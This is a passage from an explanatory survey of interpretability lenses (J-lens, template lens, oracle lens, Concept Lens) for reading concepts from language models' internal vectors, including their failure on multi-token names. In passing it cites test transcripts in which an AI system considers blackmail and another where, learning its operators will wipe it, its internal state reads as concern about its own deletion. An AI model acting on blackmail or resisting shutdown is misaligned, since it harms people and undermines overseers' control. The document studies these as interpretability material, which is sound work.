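They also gave the model ambiguous input by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the internal vector changed gradually with the mixture, but from about layer 38 it jumped from one country to the other when the mixture crossed a threshold. The theory predicts such a jump, called ignition, when information enters the workspace. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes in Sonnet 4.5 at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful.

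The paper takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience. It also does not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. The researchers found no clearly separate processors, and a language model has none of the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in the brain, at least while it computes a single token. Removing the strongest token directions made the model's accounts of its own experience more detached and mechanical, but it had the same effect on the model's description of how a person feels while waiting for bad news, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model has experiences of its own.

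*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment, and they disagree about how much of the theory the experiments support. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the discovery a landmark. In their view, conscious access is the entry of information into such a workspace, so a machine could have it. They think the J-space meets their criterion of making information globally available, and they see early signs that the model also monitors itself. They still list large differences between the model and humans, including that the model lacks a body, lasting memories of events, and activity that continues without input.

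Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more cautious in the same commentary. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if each worked through a different mechanism. The results for attention heads are averages, so they would look similar even if each head copied only some of the token directions. Butlin and his co-authors also distinguish subjective experience from access to information, and remain highly uncertain whether language models have such experience.

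Nanda takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain, but he accepts the simpler claim that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens reads approximately. The experiments that swap spiders, rhymes and numbers support this claim whether or not the theory of consciousness is right.

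## Which concepts a vocabulary of single tokens misses

Nearly every concept in the experiments so far has a single-token name, such as "spider", "France" or "rugby", because the method requires it. The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can name only concepts with single-token names, as Gurnee and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the R-lens have the same restriction because they all finish by scoring vocabulary tokens with the unembedding matrix. For any other concept, the readout may contain a fragment of the name, related words or nothing recognisable.

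### What goes missing

Many words are missing from the vocabulary because the tokenizer splits them. At one position in a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens's top entries were "black" and "ext", the beginnings of "blackmail" and presumably "extortion". On a two-step question whose unstated intermediate step was "photosynthesis", the closest entry was "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail may take "black" for a colour.

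A phrase's meaning can get lost even when each of its parts is a complete word. "Prompt injection" appears in the readouts as "prompt" and "injection", and the person reading them has to recognise that the two belong together. Even ten words can form 90 ordered pairs, and the list doesn't show which pair, if any, the model represents as a phrase.

Some abstract concepts may be only weakly related to each of many tokens, even if the model represents each concept as a single direction. Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mixture of 100 token directions at right angles to one another. Its cosine with each of them is only 0.1. In a model the size of Gemma 4 E4B, if we drew one random direction for every token in the vocabulary, the closest match to the concept would have a cosine of about 0.09, so none of the 100 tokens would stand out from chance matches.

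But a word can be missing from the readouts for reasons other than the limits of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a passage in British spelling, and it correctly wrote "colour". Yet the name of the dialect was almost absent from the readouts, as "adjective" was in the previous section.

Single-token readouts also miss relations between concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider is the one with eight legs, and "dog", "cat" and "chase" would fit a sentence in which either animal chases the other. A larger vocabulary could include fixed phrases such as "prompt injection", but it could never list every relation that a model might work out from a text.

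Small integers are harder to classify. All 48 swaps between number words in the previous section failed, but token splitting probably wasn't the reason, since common number words usually have a token each. Either the J-lens assigns these numbers the wrong directions, or the model calculates with them outside the J-space.

The problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 suggests that a concept may still be missed because no single token names it. Gurnee and colleagues broke Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors down into token directions and traced how these influenced one another. The multiplication sign appeared as "mult", and a direction for "doubled" contributed to the result 42, but the 2 never appeared. The model seems to have merged "times" and "2" into one operation. The 7 never appeared either, and the researchers suggest that the model had partly merged it into "add seven", which has no single token. If so,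 the 7 is missing for much the same reason as "photosynthesis".

Swapping the "7" direction for that of another number raised the probability of the matching answer but did not make it the most likely one. So the J-space seems to hold part of the model's information about the 7. A further test could derive directions for small numbers without the J-lens, for example by averaging over many prompts, and repeat the swap with those. If one such direction worked for several kinds of question, the model would have a general representation of the number that the J-lens misses.

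This variety makes it hard to say why a particular readout is unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the cause could be noise in the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how common each cause is.

### Why the gradient does not extend to longer words

The obvious remedy would be to compute a J-lens direction for "blackmail" in the same way as for "spider", by finding which changes to a middle-layer vector make the model more likely to write the word. But a model writes one token at a time. If the tokenizer splits the word into "black" and "mail", then

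$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{black})\,P(\text{mail}\mid\text{black}).$$

The model computes the first factor from the final vector at the current position, and the second from the final vector at the next position, where "black" is the input. The second vector doesn't exist until the text contains "black" at that position, so a backward pass can't start from it. Gurnee and colleagues explain that one would therefore have to sample the initial tokens of a word before taking the gradient of its probability.

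Stopping at the first factor loses exactly the information that matters. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to a middle-layer vector is

$$\nabla P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{mail}\mid\text{black})\,\nabla P(\text{black}) + P(\text{black})\,\nabla P(\text{mail}\mid\text{black}).$$

The first term points in the same direction as the gradient for "black" alone, whether the concept is "blackmail", "black hole" or "black coffee". Only the second term distinguishes them. Suppose "black" has a probability of 0.02 and is followed by "mail" with probability 0.3 and by "coffee" with probability 0.1. "Blackmail" then has a probability of 0.006 and "black coffee" 0.002. If a change to the vector doubles the probability of "black" but leaves the 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged, both products double, and "blackmail" remains three times as likely as "black coffee".

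One could insert "black" into suitable texts and run the backward pass from the position after it. Each word would then need its own texts, because the 128,000 tokens in the standard J-lens recipe contain few or no examples of most long words. The result might also be misleading. Once "black" is in the text, the model can often predict "mail" from that token and the context, so the earlier vector may have little effect on the probability of "mail" even if that vector represents blackmail.

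### Why adding or averaging the parts fails

Combining the token directions that the J-lens already has would take less compute. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* objects that addition ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same sum and the same average. A combined direction also responds to each of its parts separately, so a vector that represents black coffee will score well on "black hole" because of the shared "black".

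The direction for a phrase may not lie between the directions for its words. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "black" and (0, 1, 0) for "hole", and the model represents the astronomical object along (0, 0, 1). The average of the two token directions is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A vector for black coffee that contains one unit of "black" has a dot product of 0.5 with this average, while the vector for a black hole has a dot product of 0.

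Averaging the tokens' scores gives the same result as scoring their average direction, because each score is an inner product.

The same paper tested how well a word's parts can recover the direction for the whole word. It used 500 words that are single tokens in all five of the models it studied, so each word already has its own J-lens direction to compare against. The researchers split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", built a direction from the pieces, and checked whether the closest of the 500 original directions belonged to the original word. Their own method derives a direction from the vectors that the model computes after processing both pieces.

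| Model | First piece | Average of both pieces | Derived from the model's later vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 66.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.0% | 23.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2% | 66.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 99.8% |

Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, so the pieces carry information about the word. But averaging them picks the wrong word at least a third of the time, and in Gemma it does worse than using the first piece alone. The test is also fairly easy, because it has only 500 candidates instead of a whole vocabulary.

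### Results by token length

To test how much this matters in practice, Gurnee and colleagues wrote new multi-step questions in which the unspoken concept had a name of one to four tokens. They tested readouts on 126 questions and counted a success if the concept appeared in the top ten. They tested swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones, and counted a success if the answer changed to match the new concept.

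The J-lens was good at finding single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply for concepts with longer names. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help, as expected from the argument above. Swaps also worked much less often for multi-token concepts.

One of the researchers' questions asks for the nationality of a composer identified only by two of his ballets, *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. The model outputs "Russian". Intervening on the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", did not change the answer to "German". These fragments may help the model spell the names, but they evidently don't control the model's information about the composers.

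The J-lens had no direction for reading these concepts with longer names, although the information was present in the model. The template lens, which gives each word on a list its own direction, did about equally well at every name length on the same questions. The model is therefore unlikely to represent these concepts less clearly, even though longer names tend to belong to rarer things.

When a concept is a phrase of several tokens, a lens can often still detect the first one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was given a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, which should lead to "event horizon" by way of "black hole". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24. Later methods use such fragments as clues to the complete phrase.

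### How models assemble words from pieces

A direction for "photosynthesis" is worth looking for only if the model treats the word as a unit. Two papers from 2024 found evidence that models do this when they read text. One of them, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues), notes that Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model must therefore get the word's meaning from something other than the individual tokens.

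The researchers trained linear probes to recover, from the vector at one position, the token at that position and its neighbours. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy fell steeply in the early layers. For example, they soon became much worse at recovering "Star" and "Wars" from the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars". This didn't happen at "Star", or at other kinds of token. The researchers call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. However, a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the vector may retain more information about the pieces than the probes detect.

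They also used erasure to search text for sequences that a model treats as units. Of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles with Llama 2, 44.9% were multi-token words or names. With Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the share was 5%, and the sequences included longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". A larger vocabulary may therefore shift the problem from words to phrases, but this evidence is weak because the search missed the great majority of multi-token words and names.

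Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether a single vector can represent a whole word. They first split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input vectors for all tokens. At layer 15 of Llama 2, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

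Words that have no single token of their own have no vocabulary vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an internal vector into a new prompt and has the model put it into words. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the vector from the word's last token in place of the word. The model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases with vectors from the best layers, and it recovered 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. They describe the words that a model can recover in this way as its inner lexicon, which is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

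They also found where the words might come from. In the first layers, the last piece of a word drew heavily on the pieces before it. For 85% of the words tested, an MLP then added a vector that promoted the whole word, before the word became readable in the residual stream.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out this process in more detail in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Llama 2 reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied an early layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model's late-layer vector came to resemble the one for "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, copying this output closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction.

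When two words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do when split after "fo", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Attention and the MLP had the same roles in all twelve models tested. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, combining the pieces took about two layers for two-piece words and about six for six-piece words.

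The process can also fail. Llama 2 processed "ad" plus "vanced" as the word "advanced" and predicted continuations like "technology". But after "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word. A lens with a larger vocabulary would probably not find "advanced" there either, because the model has not combined the tokens into that word.

A model's inner lexicon also contains partial words that form on the way to whole words, and these may mean little to a person who reads them. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the Patchscopes test to parts of words in several languages. The name "Layla" consists of the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" was readable at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth.

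Common names behave much like words. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the vector at the last token of a name and trained one additional input vector that prompts the model to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The rate was only 9% for random three-token sequences, so the method doesn't just recover whatever tokens came before. Success depended mainly on how often a name occurs in training text and much less on how many tokens it has.

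The rate for one of these models, Phi-2, rose from 64% to 93% when the original text was also available. Morand and colleagues conclude that the vector at the last token generally doesn't store the whole name, since the model can retrieve it from the text when needed. The model can't do this for an unspoken concept, because the concept's name isn't in the text.

All the evidence on reading comes from words in the input, which limits what it can show about lenses. The pieces of "Northeastern" and "Layla" were in the input, but when "photosynthesis" is an unspoken step, the model has no pieces to assemble. Busigin and Pinter also studied only words that have a single-token form, and they leave open whether their mechanism applies to words that never had one.

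In the test with "air" and "port", the J-lens direction for "airport", which comes from its effect on what the model writes, closely matched a direction derived from reading the two pieces. The model therefore seems to use similar directions for a word it has read and a word it might write, which is partial evidence that it also uses them when thinking of the word. The composer question is better evidence for names that are always several tokens long. Swapping whole-name directions from the template lens changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", although neither composer's name was in the question.

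### How coverage depends on the tokenizer and the language

The concepts that a single-token lens can name depend on the model's vocabulary, which the developers fixed before training, mostly by counting frequent strings. Even capitalization can change how many tokens a word takes. Feucht and colleagues note that Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

No study has yet measured a lens's coverage across languages, so it has to be inferred from research on tokenizers. The most relevant measure is the single-token retention rate, which Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Fertility*. For a tokenizer $T$ and a list of $n$ words, it is

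$$\text{STRR} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|T(w_i)| = 1\,\big],$$

the percentage of words that the tokenizer keeps as one token. If it keeps "spider" and "France" whole but splits "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", the rate for these four words is 50%.

Nayeem and colleagues measured how often six tokenizers kept a word whole, using 1,000 common words and their translations. The tokenizers kept the vast majority of the English words whole. The rate was also high for Chinese, especially with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and it was lowest for Hindi with every tokenizer. These were very common words, so the rates for technical terms and names are probably much lower, even in English.

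The more common measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) reports a fertility of about 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German with one recent OpenAI tokenizer, and between 2.2 and 3.7 for Czech and Polish across tokenizers. He warns that these figures are more reliable for comparing tokenizers within a language than for comparing languages. Another drawback for lenses is that an average doesn't show which words are single tokens. For example, Chinese had the highest fertility in the study by Nayeem and colleagues, although many common Chinese words are single tokens.

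Enlarging the vocabulary helps less than the increase in size suggests. Gubler found that a two-megabyte sample of text in one language uses, on average, 16.8% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens but only 5.3% of Gemma 3's 262,145. That is about 8,400 tokens for GPT-2 and 13,900 for Gemma 3, so a vocabulary about five times as large provides only about 1.6 times as many tokens for an average language. Most of the remaining tokens are for other languages and scripts.

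The same content can take far more tokens in one script than in another. Mehta and colleagues found that with Qwen3's tokenizer, Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia, another Indian language, needs about ten times as many. At that rate, many tokens are parts of words or even parts of characters, so a readout in Odia would contain few recognisable words.

A lens can still be useful on Hindi text. Models often represent a concept in a form that a lens decodes as an English word, as Wendler and colleagues found with "flower" in Llama 2, so the Hindi word for "rain" might well appear as "rain". A lens is most likely to miss concepts that have no single-token name in any language the tokenizer covers well, such as local institutions, foods and people. This is again an inference. The text used to fit the lens also affects which language its readouts tend to be in.

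The set of concepts a lens can name can also change between model versions. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier Claude tokenizers did. The published J-lens results on Claude come mostly from earlier models such as Sonnet 4.5. If the extra tokens come from splitting words that used to be whole, a J-lens for a newer Claude would be able to name fewer concepts, even if the model represents more. The token count doesn't show which words changed, so anyone using a lens to watch for particular concepts would need to check whether their names are still single tokens in each new tokenizer.

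## The template lens, which gives whole words a direction

The template lens gives every word or phrase on a chosen list one direction per layer, called its template. In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues derive each template from the vectors inside the model just before it would output the word or phrase. "Blackmail" therefore gets a direction that doesn't come from "black" and "mail", so it no longer matters how the tokenizer splits the word.

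### How to build a template

The researchers began with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Have Claude write short passages on varied topics and in varied styles, each of which ends just before $w$ would naturally come and never uses $w$.
2. Run the model on these passages and average its residual-stream vectors at the last position, which gives a mean vector $\mu_w$ for each layer.
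3. Subtract $\mu$, the mean over all words.
4. Multiply the result by the regularised inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the vectors vary over all the passages.

In symbols, with $\lambda$ a small positive number and $I$ the identity matrix, the template at a given layer is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Without the ban on $w$, the average would partly reflect a word the model has just read. Varying the topics helps average out what any one passage is about. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what the ends of all the passages have in common, such as an unfinished sentence.

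The inverse covariance corrects for coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates. The first measures how formal the text is and has a variance of 100, and the second has a variance of 1. The vectors before "blackmail" differ from the overall mean by (5, 2) on average. If we used this difference as the direction, a contract that has nothing to do with blackmail, at (10, 0) from the mean, would score 50, while a typical blackmail passage would score 29. The inverse covariance divides each coordinate by its variance, so the direction becomes (0.05, 2). The contract then scores 0.5 and the blackmail passage 4.25.

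The term $\lambda I$ keeps very small variances from producing very large factors in this division. A coordinate with a variance of 0.0001 would otherwise be multiplied by 10,000, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ the factor is about 99. Reconstructions of the method that use few passages depend on this term. In *Template lens*, the pseudonymous developer ec75hash (2026) first fitted templates for the open model Qwen3.6-27B with 624 passages. The model's vectors have 5,120 numbers, far more than the number of passages, so the covariance matrix would have had no inverse without $\lambda I$.

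The template lens reads a vector by taking its inner product with every template for that layer and ranking the words by score, without using the unembedding matrix. Swaps work as they do with the J-lens, but with templates in place of token directions.

### The link to the Jacobian lens

Unlike a J-lens direction, a template requires no derivatives, so a word can have one however many tokens it takes. Gurnee and colleagues connect the two methods through Stein's lemma, the theorem that related the average Jacobian to a regression. If $x$ is a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a differentiable function that returns one number, then

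$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

The left side is the average gradient of $g$, and the right side contains no gradient. For example, let $x$ be a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 4, and let $g(x) = x^2 + 3x$. The gradient is $2x + 3$, which averages 3. On the right, $x\,g(x) = x^3 + 3x^2$. The first term averages 0 and the second averages 12, so dividing by the variance also gives 3.

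Now let $x$ be a residual-stream vector and $g(x)$ the probability that the text continues with $w$. The left side is then roughly what the J-lens would compute for $w$. On the right, weighting each vector by the probability of $w$ and averaging gives $P(w)(\mu_w - \mu)$, where $P(w)$ is how often $w$ occurs overall. Apart from $\lambda$, the right side is therefore the template times a positive number. If the lemma applied exactly, the template would point along an average gradient that is impractical to compute directly.

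It does not apply exactly, because the vectors aren't Gaussian. Suppose the $x$ in the example is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Its mean is still 0 and the average slope is still 3, but the right side now gives 4. The error comes from the curved term $x^2$, since the two sides always agree for a linear function. Yan and colleagues show that the error in general is the average product of the output's deviation from its mean and a measure of how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian at that point.

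As with the regression, the output also depends on vectors at other positions, so a template can include features that merely occur alongside the information the model uses.

Even if both assumptions held, the two lenses would measure slightly different things. The J-lens uses derivatives of the final vectors, including those at later positions, while the template lens uses the gradient of $g$, the probability of the next word. Raising a word's score by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.001 by only about 0.0001. The gradient of a probability therefore gives more weight to contexts where the word is already fairly likely.

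ec75hash compared the two kinds of direction for five words that are single tokens in Qwen3.6-27B, one of which happens to be "blackmail". The median cosine was 0.115, an angle of about 83 degrees. Random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so the two are related but far from identical. The angle probably exaggerates how much their readouts differ. The inverse covariance enlarges coordinates in which the vectors hardly vary, and these can turn a direction a long way without changing the scores of real vectors much.

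### What it reads and changes

On the blackmail transcript, the template lens gave "blackmail" at the same layer and position where the J-lens gave only fragments. It also ranked "photosynthesis" first on the question in which photosynthesis was an unstated step.

On the multi-step questions from the previous section, Gurnee and colleagues found that the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, in both readouts and swaps. On single-token concepts, it was slightly worse than the J-lens at readouts and somewhat better at swaps. The order was reversed on the older set of 50 two-step questions, so neither lens has a clear advantage on single-token concepts.

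ec75hash found a similar pattern with 12 words and phrases in Qwen3.6-27B, using new passages that end just before the word:

| Tokens in the name | Template lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the template lens chose among only 12 entries, while the J-lens had to rank the name's first token in the top ten of 248,320. With a list of 175 words, many of them near-synonyms related to deception, the template lens put the right word first for only 31% of passages and in the top ten for 52%. Nearly perfect scores on a short list are therefore weak evidence of how well the lens would do with a list of 12,700.

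These passages also test words the model is about to say. Another test used prompts that describe concepts such as vertigo and procrastination without naming them. Four of these concepts scored 10 to 16 standard deviations above their usual level at the words that suggest them. The lens found nothing at the positions just before the answer, so a user has to read the positions where the model infers the concept.

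The composer question gives the clearest example of an intervention that the J-lens could not perform. Using templates, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". When they made the reverse swap on a Beethoven question, the answer changed the other way.

This shows that the templates affect the answer, but they may do so without changing which composer the model represents. Passages that lead up to "Tchaikovsky" probably often mention Russia. If so, the "Tchaikovsky" template would contain some of the direction for "Russian", and the swap would insert part of the new answer. A good test would be to compare the depths at which concept swaps and answer swaps take effect, as the researchers did for J-lens directions.

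Results on open models are weaker. ec75hash added the difference between the two composers' mean vectors, without the inverse covariance, and changed Qwen's answer from Russia to Germany. In the reverse direction, the model began to write about Tchaikovsky but did not change its answer. A control that replaced "fire" with "mirror" also disturbed the text, so this intervention is much cruder than a swap. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports little success with template directions in five open models, though its procedure also differed from the original swap.

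### Correlation in place of measured effect

A template describes what vectors have in common when a certain word is coming, whether or not the later layers use that shared pattern. To cover whole words, the template lens therefore relies on correlations instead of the effects that the J-lens measures, which explains its most serious defect.

In early layers, the template lens's readouts sometimes show the answer before the intermediate concept, much as the tuned lens's do. Both methods fit a linear predictor of the model's output. For example, passages that lead up to "eight" might often be about spiders, so the template for "eight" would include some of the "spider" direction. A vector that represents a spider could then score highly on "eight" before the model has retrieved the number of legs.

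The Qwen templates capture some correlations that the model did not compute. Before the first layer, the vector at the end of a passage depends only on the passage's last token, yet the lens picked the right one of the 12 words 31% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. No layer had processed the passage yet, so the templates must have captured which tokens tend to come before which words.

More passages would make the averages more accurate, but the averages would still not measure effects. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the average Jacobian can account for almost any share of the vectors' variance, so the variance along a direction is a poor guide to its effect. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements to the method would reduce the problem, but do not specify how.

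The template lens can be checked directly at the last layer, where the model's own unembedding matrix determines the next token. On transcripts where the model's next word was on the list, the template lens had that word in its top ten only 67% of the time, and the J-lens predicted the next token more reliably. Normalising the vector before scoring it helped somewhat. Since the template lens misses a third of the words where they should be easiest to read, it probably makes mistakes in earlier layers too, where they are harder to detect.

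A small set of words also appears near the top of many readouts where they seem irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the list, which works but would also hide them when they are relevant. ec75hash measured each word's average score and spread over 3,936 positions in Wikipedia text, and reports how far a new score lies above that average. This should handle them better, since a word that scores highly everywhere must score even higher to stand out.

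Templates also depend on the quality of the passages. For 13 of the 175 words, including "scheming" and "duplicity", Qwen rarely ranked the intended word among its 50 most likely next tokens at the end of the passages. Another model had written the passages, so the averages came from places where that model expected the word and Qwen mostly did not. Keeping only the passages on which Qwen agreed made the lens less accurate, because too few remained. Words with several meanings cause a different error. The template for "bluff", which was meant for deception, also responded to "cliff".

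### The cost of a fixed list

Each word takes a few hundred forward passes. At 200 per word, a list of 12,700 words takes about 2.5 million, roughly as many as the backward passes in the full J-lens recipe for a model as wide as Gemma 4 E4B. But the J-lens recipe gives directions for all 262,144 of that model's tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports that building a template lens takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU, and that having a model write the passages costs another $1,500 to $2,000. Adding a word later takes little work, because the covariance matrix can be reused and only the new word needs passages.

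The method also works for phrases if someone lists them. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens with 13,174 entries, such as "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means", and an extended version with 557 more phrases.

Even long lists missed most of the unstated concepts in the tests of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. A list of 12,800 common concepts contained only 10.8% of the unstated concepts in 2,400 questions, and a list three times as long contained 25.7%. These figures count only exact matches, so a list with a close synonym of the target might still help a reader. The problem is much worse for phrases, because 12,700 words can form about 161 million ordered pairs, and a user can't know in advance which of them a model will represent.

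## Reading phrases that were not listed in advance

To read a phrase that nobody listed in advance, a lens must generate the phrase and then get a direction for it, so that researchers can check whether the vector points that way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe the template lens and the oracle lens. The oracle lens trains a separate model for each step.

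### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 in four stages:

1. Train a reconstructor, a model that takes a phrase and outputs a direction, to reproduce template directions. The phrases come from text that the model wrote as an assistant.
2. Use the reconstructor to make a dictionary of phrase directions, and break recorded vectors down into sums of a few of them.
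3. Train a second model, the oracle, to output those phrases when it receives the vector.
4. Freeze the reconstructor and improve the oracle by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for phrases whose directions rebuild more of the vector.

To read a new vector $h$, one samples $K$ phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$ from the oracle, turns each into a direction $R(p_i)$ with the reconstructor, and finds the non-negative weights $c_i$ that minimise

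$$\Big\| h - \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i R(p_i) \Big\|^2.$$

A phrase with almost the same direction as an earlier one barely reduces this error, so the oracle can reduce it more by proposing phrases about different things.

On new transcripts, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance in the assistant's replies. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which keeps a few large coordinates from dominating the figure. The 31% is not comparable with the J-space's share of at most 10%, both because of this rescaling and because the J-space's share was measured against random directions.

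In most of the published examples, the oracle gives ten phrases of four tokens each. When the model read a program that changes a dictionary while looping over it, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". A single-token lens could have shown "delete" and "keys" but not how they were related. Python reports this bug as a RuntimeError, so either the model or the oracle had the name wrong. In another example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen, and the oracle gave "this dosage be toxic and" before the assistant replied.

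At most positions, the phrases are guesses about the upcoming text. After "for k" in a program, the oracle gave the code that usually follows. At full stops, line breaks and other boundaries, the phrases are often comments on the situation. In a transcript where an AI system learns from an email that its operators will wipe it, the oracle gave "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the email's timestamp. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the comment was not a prediction of the next words. The reward treats all positions alike, so they suggest that the vectors themselves differ between the two kinds of position.

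These examples are a selection, and the results shown for two of the nine prompts are the best of five attempts. Like the template lens, this lens relies on correlations, and preparing it takes a lot of compute. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that preparing a public version for a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 GPU.

### How Concept Lens finds and scores a phrase

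In the same paper, Xijie Gong, Huang and Wang introduce Concept Lens, which trains no extra models. It uses the model under study to generate candidate phrases and obtain their directions. The method builds on an existing J-lens or R-lens and has two stages, PROPOSE and SCORE.

PROPOSE starts from the fragments that a single-token lens can find. For the event-horizon prompt described earlier, one fragment is "black". PROPOSE takes up to 60 such tokens from the top 100 at each layer. It then gives the model the original prompt, a statement that a model reading that prompt will think of a concept, and one of the tokens as the concept's first token. The model completes the phrase, with a limit of four tokens, and PROPOSE keeps at most 25 candidates per layer. In this example, one candidate is "black hole".

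SCORE has to find a direction for each candidate. It does this in four steps:

1. Put the candidate into a fixed carrier text, which asks the model to remember the concept "black hole" and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
2. Record the model's vectors at positions in the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual vector for each position, and take a weighted average of the results.
3. Convert this average from the layer where SCORE recorded it to the layer being read.
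4. Measure how closely the converted direction aligns with the vector being read.

The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so any difference between two candidates' vectors must come from the candidates. The model has processed the whole phrase by then, so the direction can depend on word order. To set the weights in step 2, the developers used 300 single-token words and gave more weight to positions whose vectors agreed better with the words' J-lens directions. These directions identified 98.0 to 99.8% of the split words, such as "airport", in the test described earlier.

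Step 3 is necessary because the same concept can have different directions at different layers. Let $v_c$ be the direction at the carrier layer, and let $J_c$ and $J_s$ be the average Jacobians at the carrier layer and at the layer being read. SCORE looks for the direction $v$ that has the same average effect on the final layer, using ridge regression:

$$\min_v \; \|J_s v - J_c v_c\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2.$$

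The $\lambda$ term penalises long vectors. If a change of size 1 along some direction at layer $s$ moves the final vector by $\sigma$, the solution reproduces a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the effect required from that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 99% for $\sigma = 10$ and 1% for $\sigma = 0.1$. Without the penalty, the solution would reproduce the full effect even for $\sigma = 0.1$, which takes a change ten times as large as the effect, so small errors in $v_c$ could dominate the result.

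In step 4, SCORE multiplies both the converted direction and the vector being read by $J_s$, applies the model's final normalisation, scales the candidate's side to length 1, and takes the inner product. It scores every vocabulary token the same way, so "black hole" is ranked together with "black" and all the other tokens. How likely the model was to write the phrase in the first stage does not affect the score.

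### The 2,400 prompts

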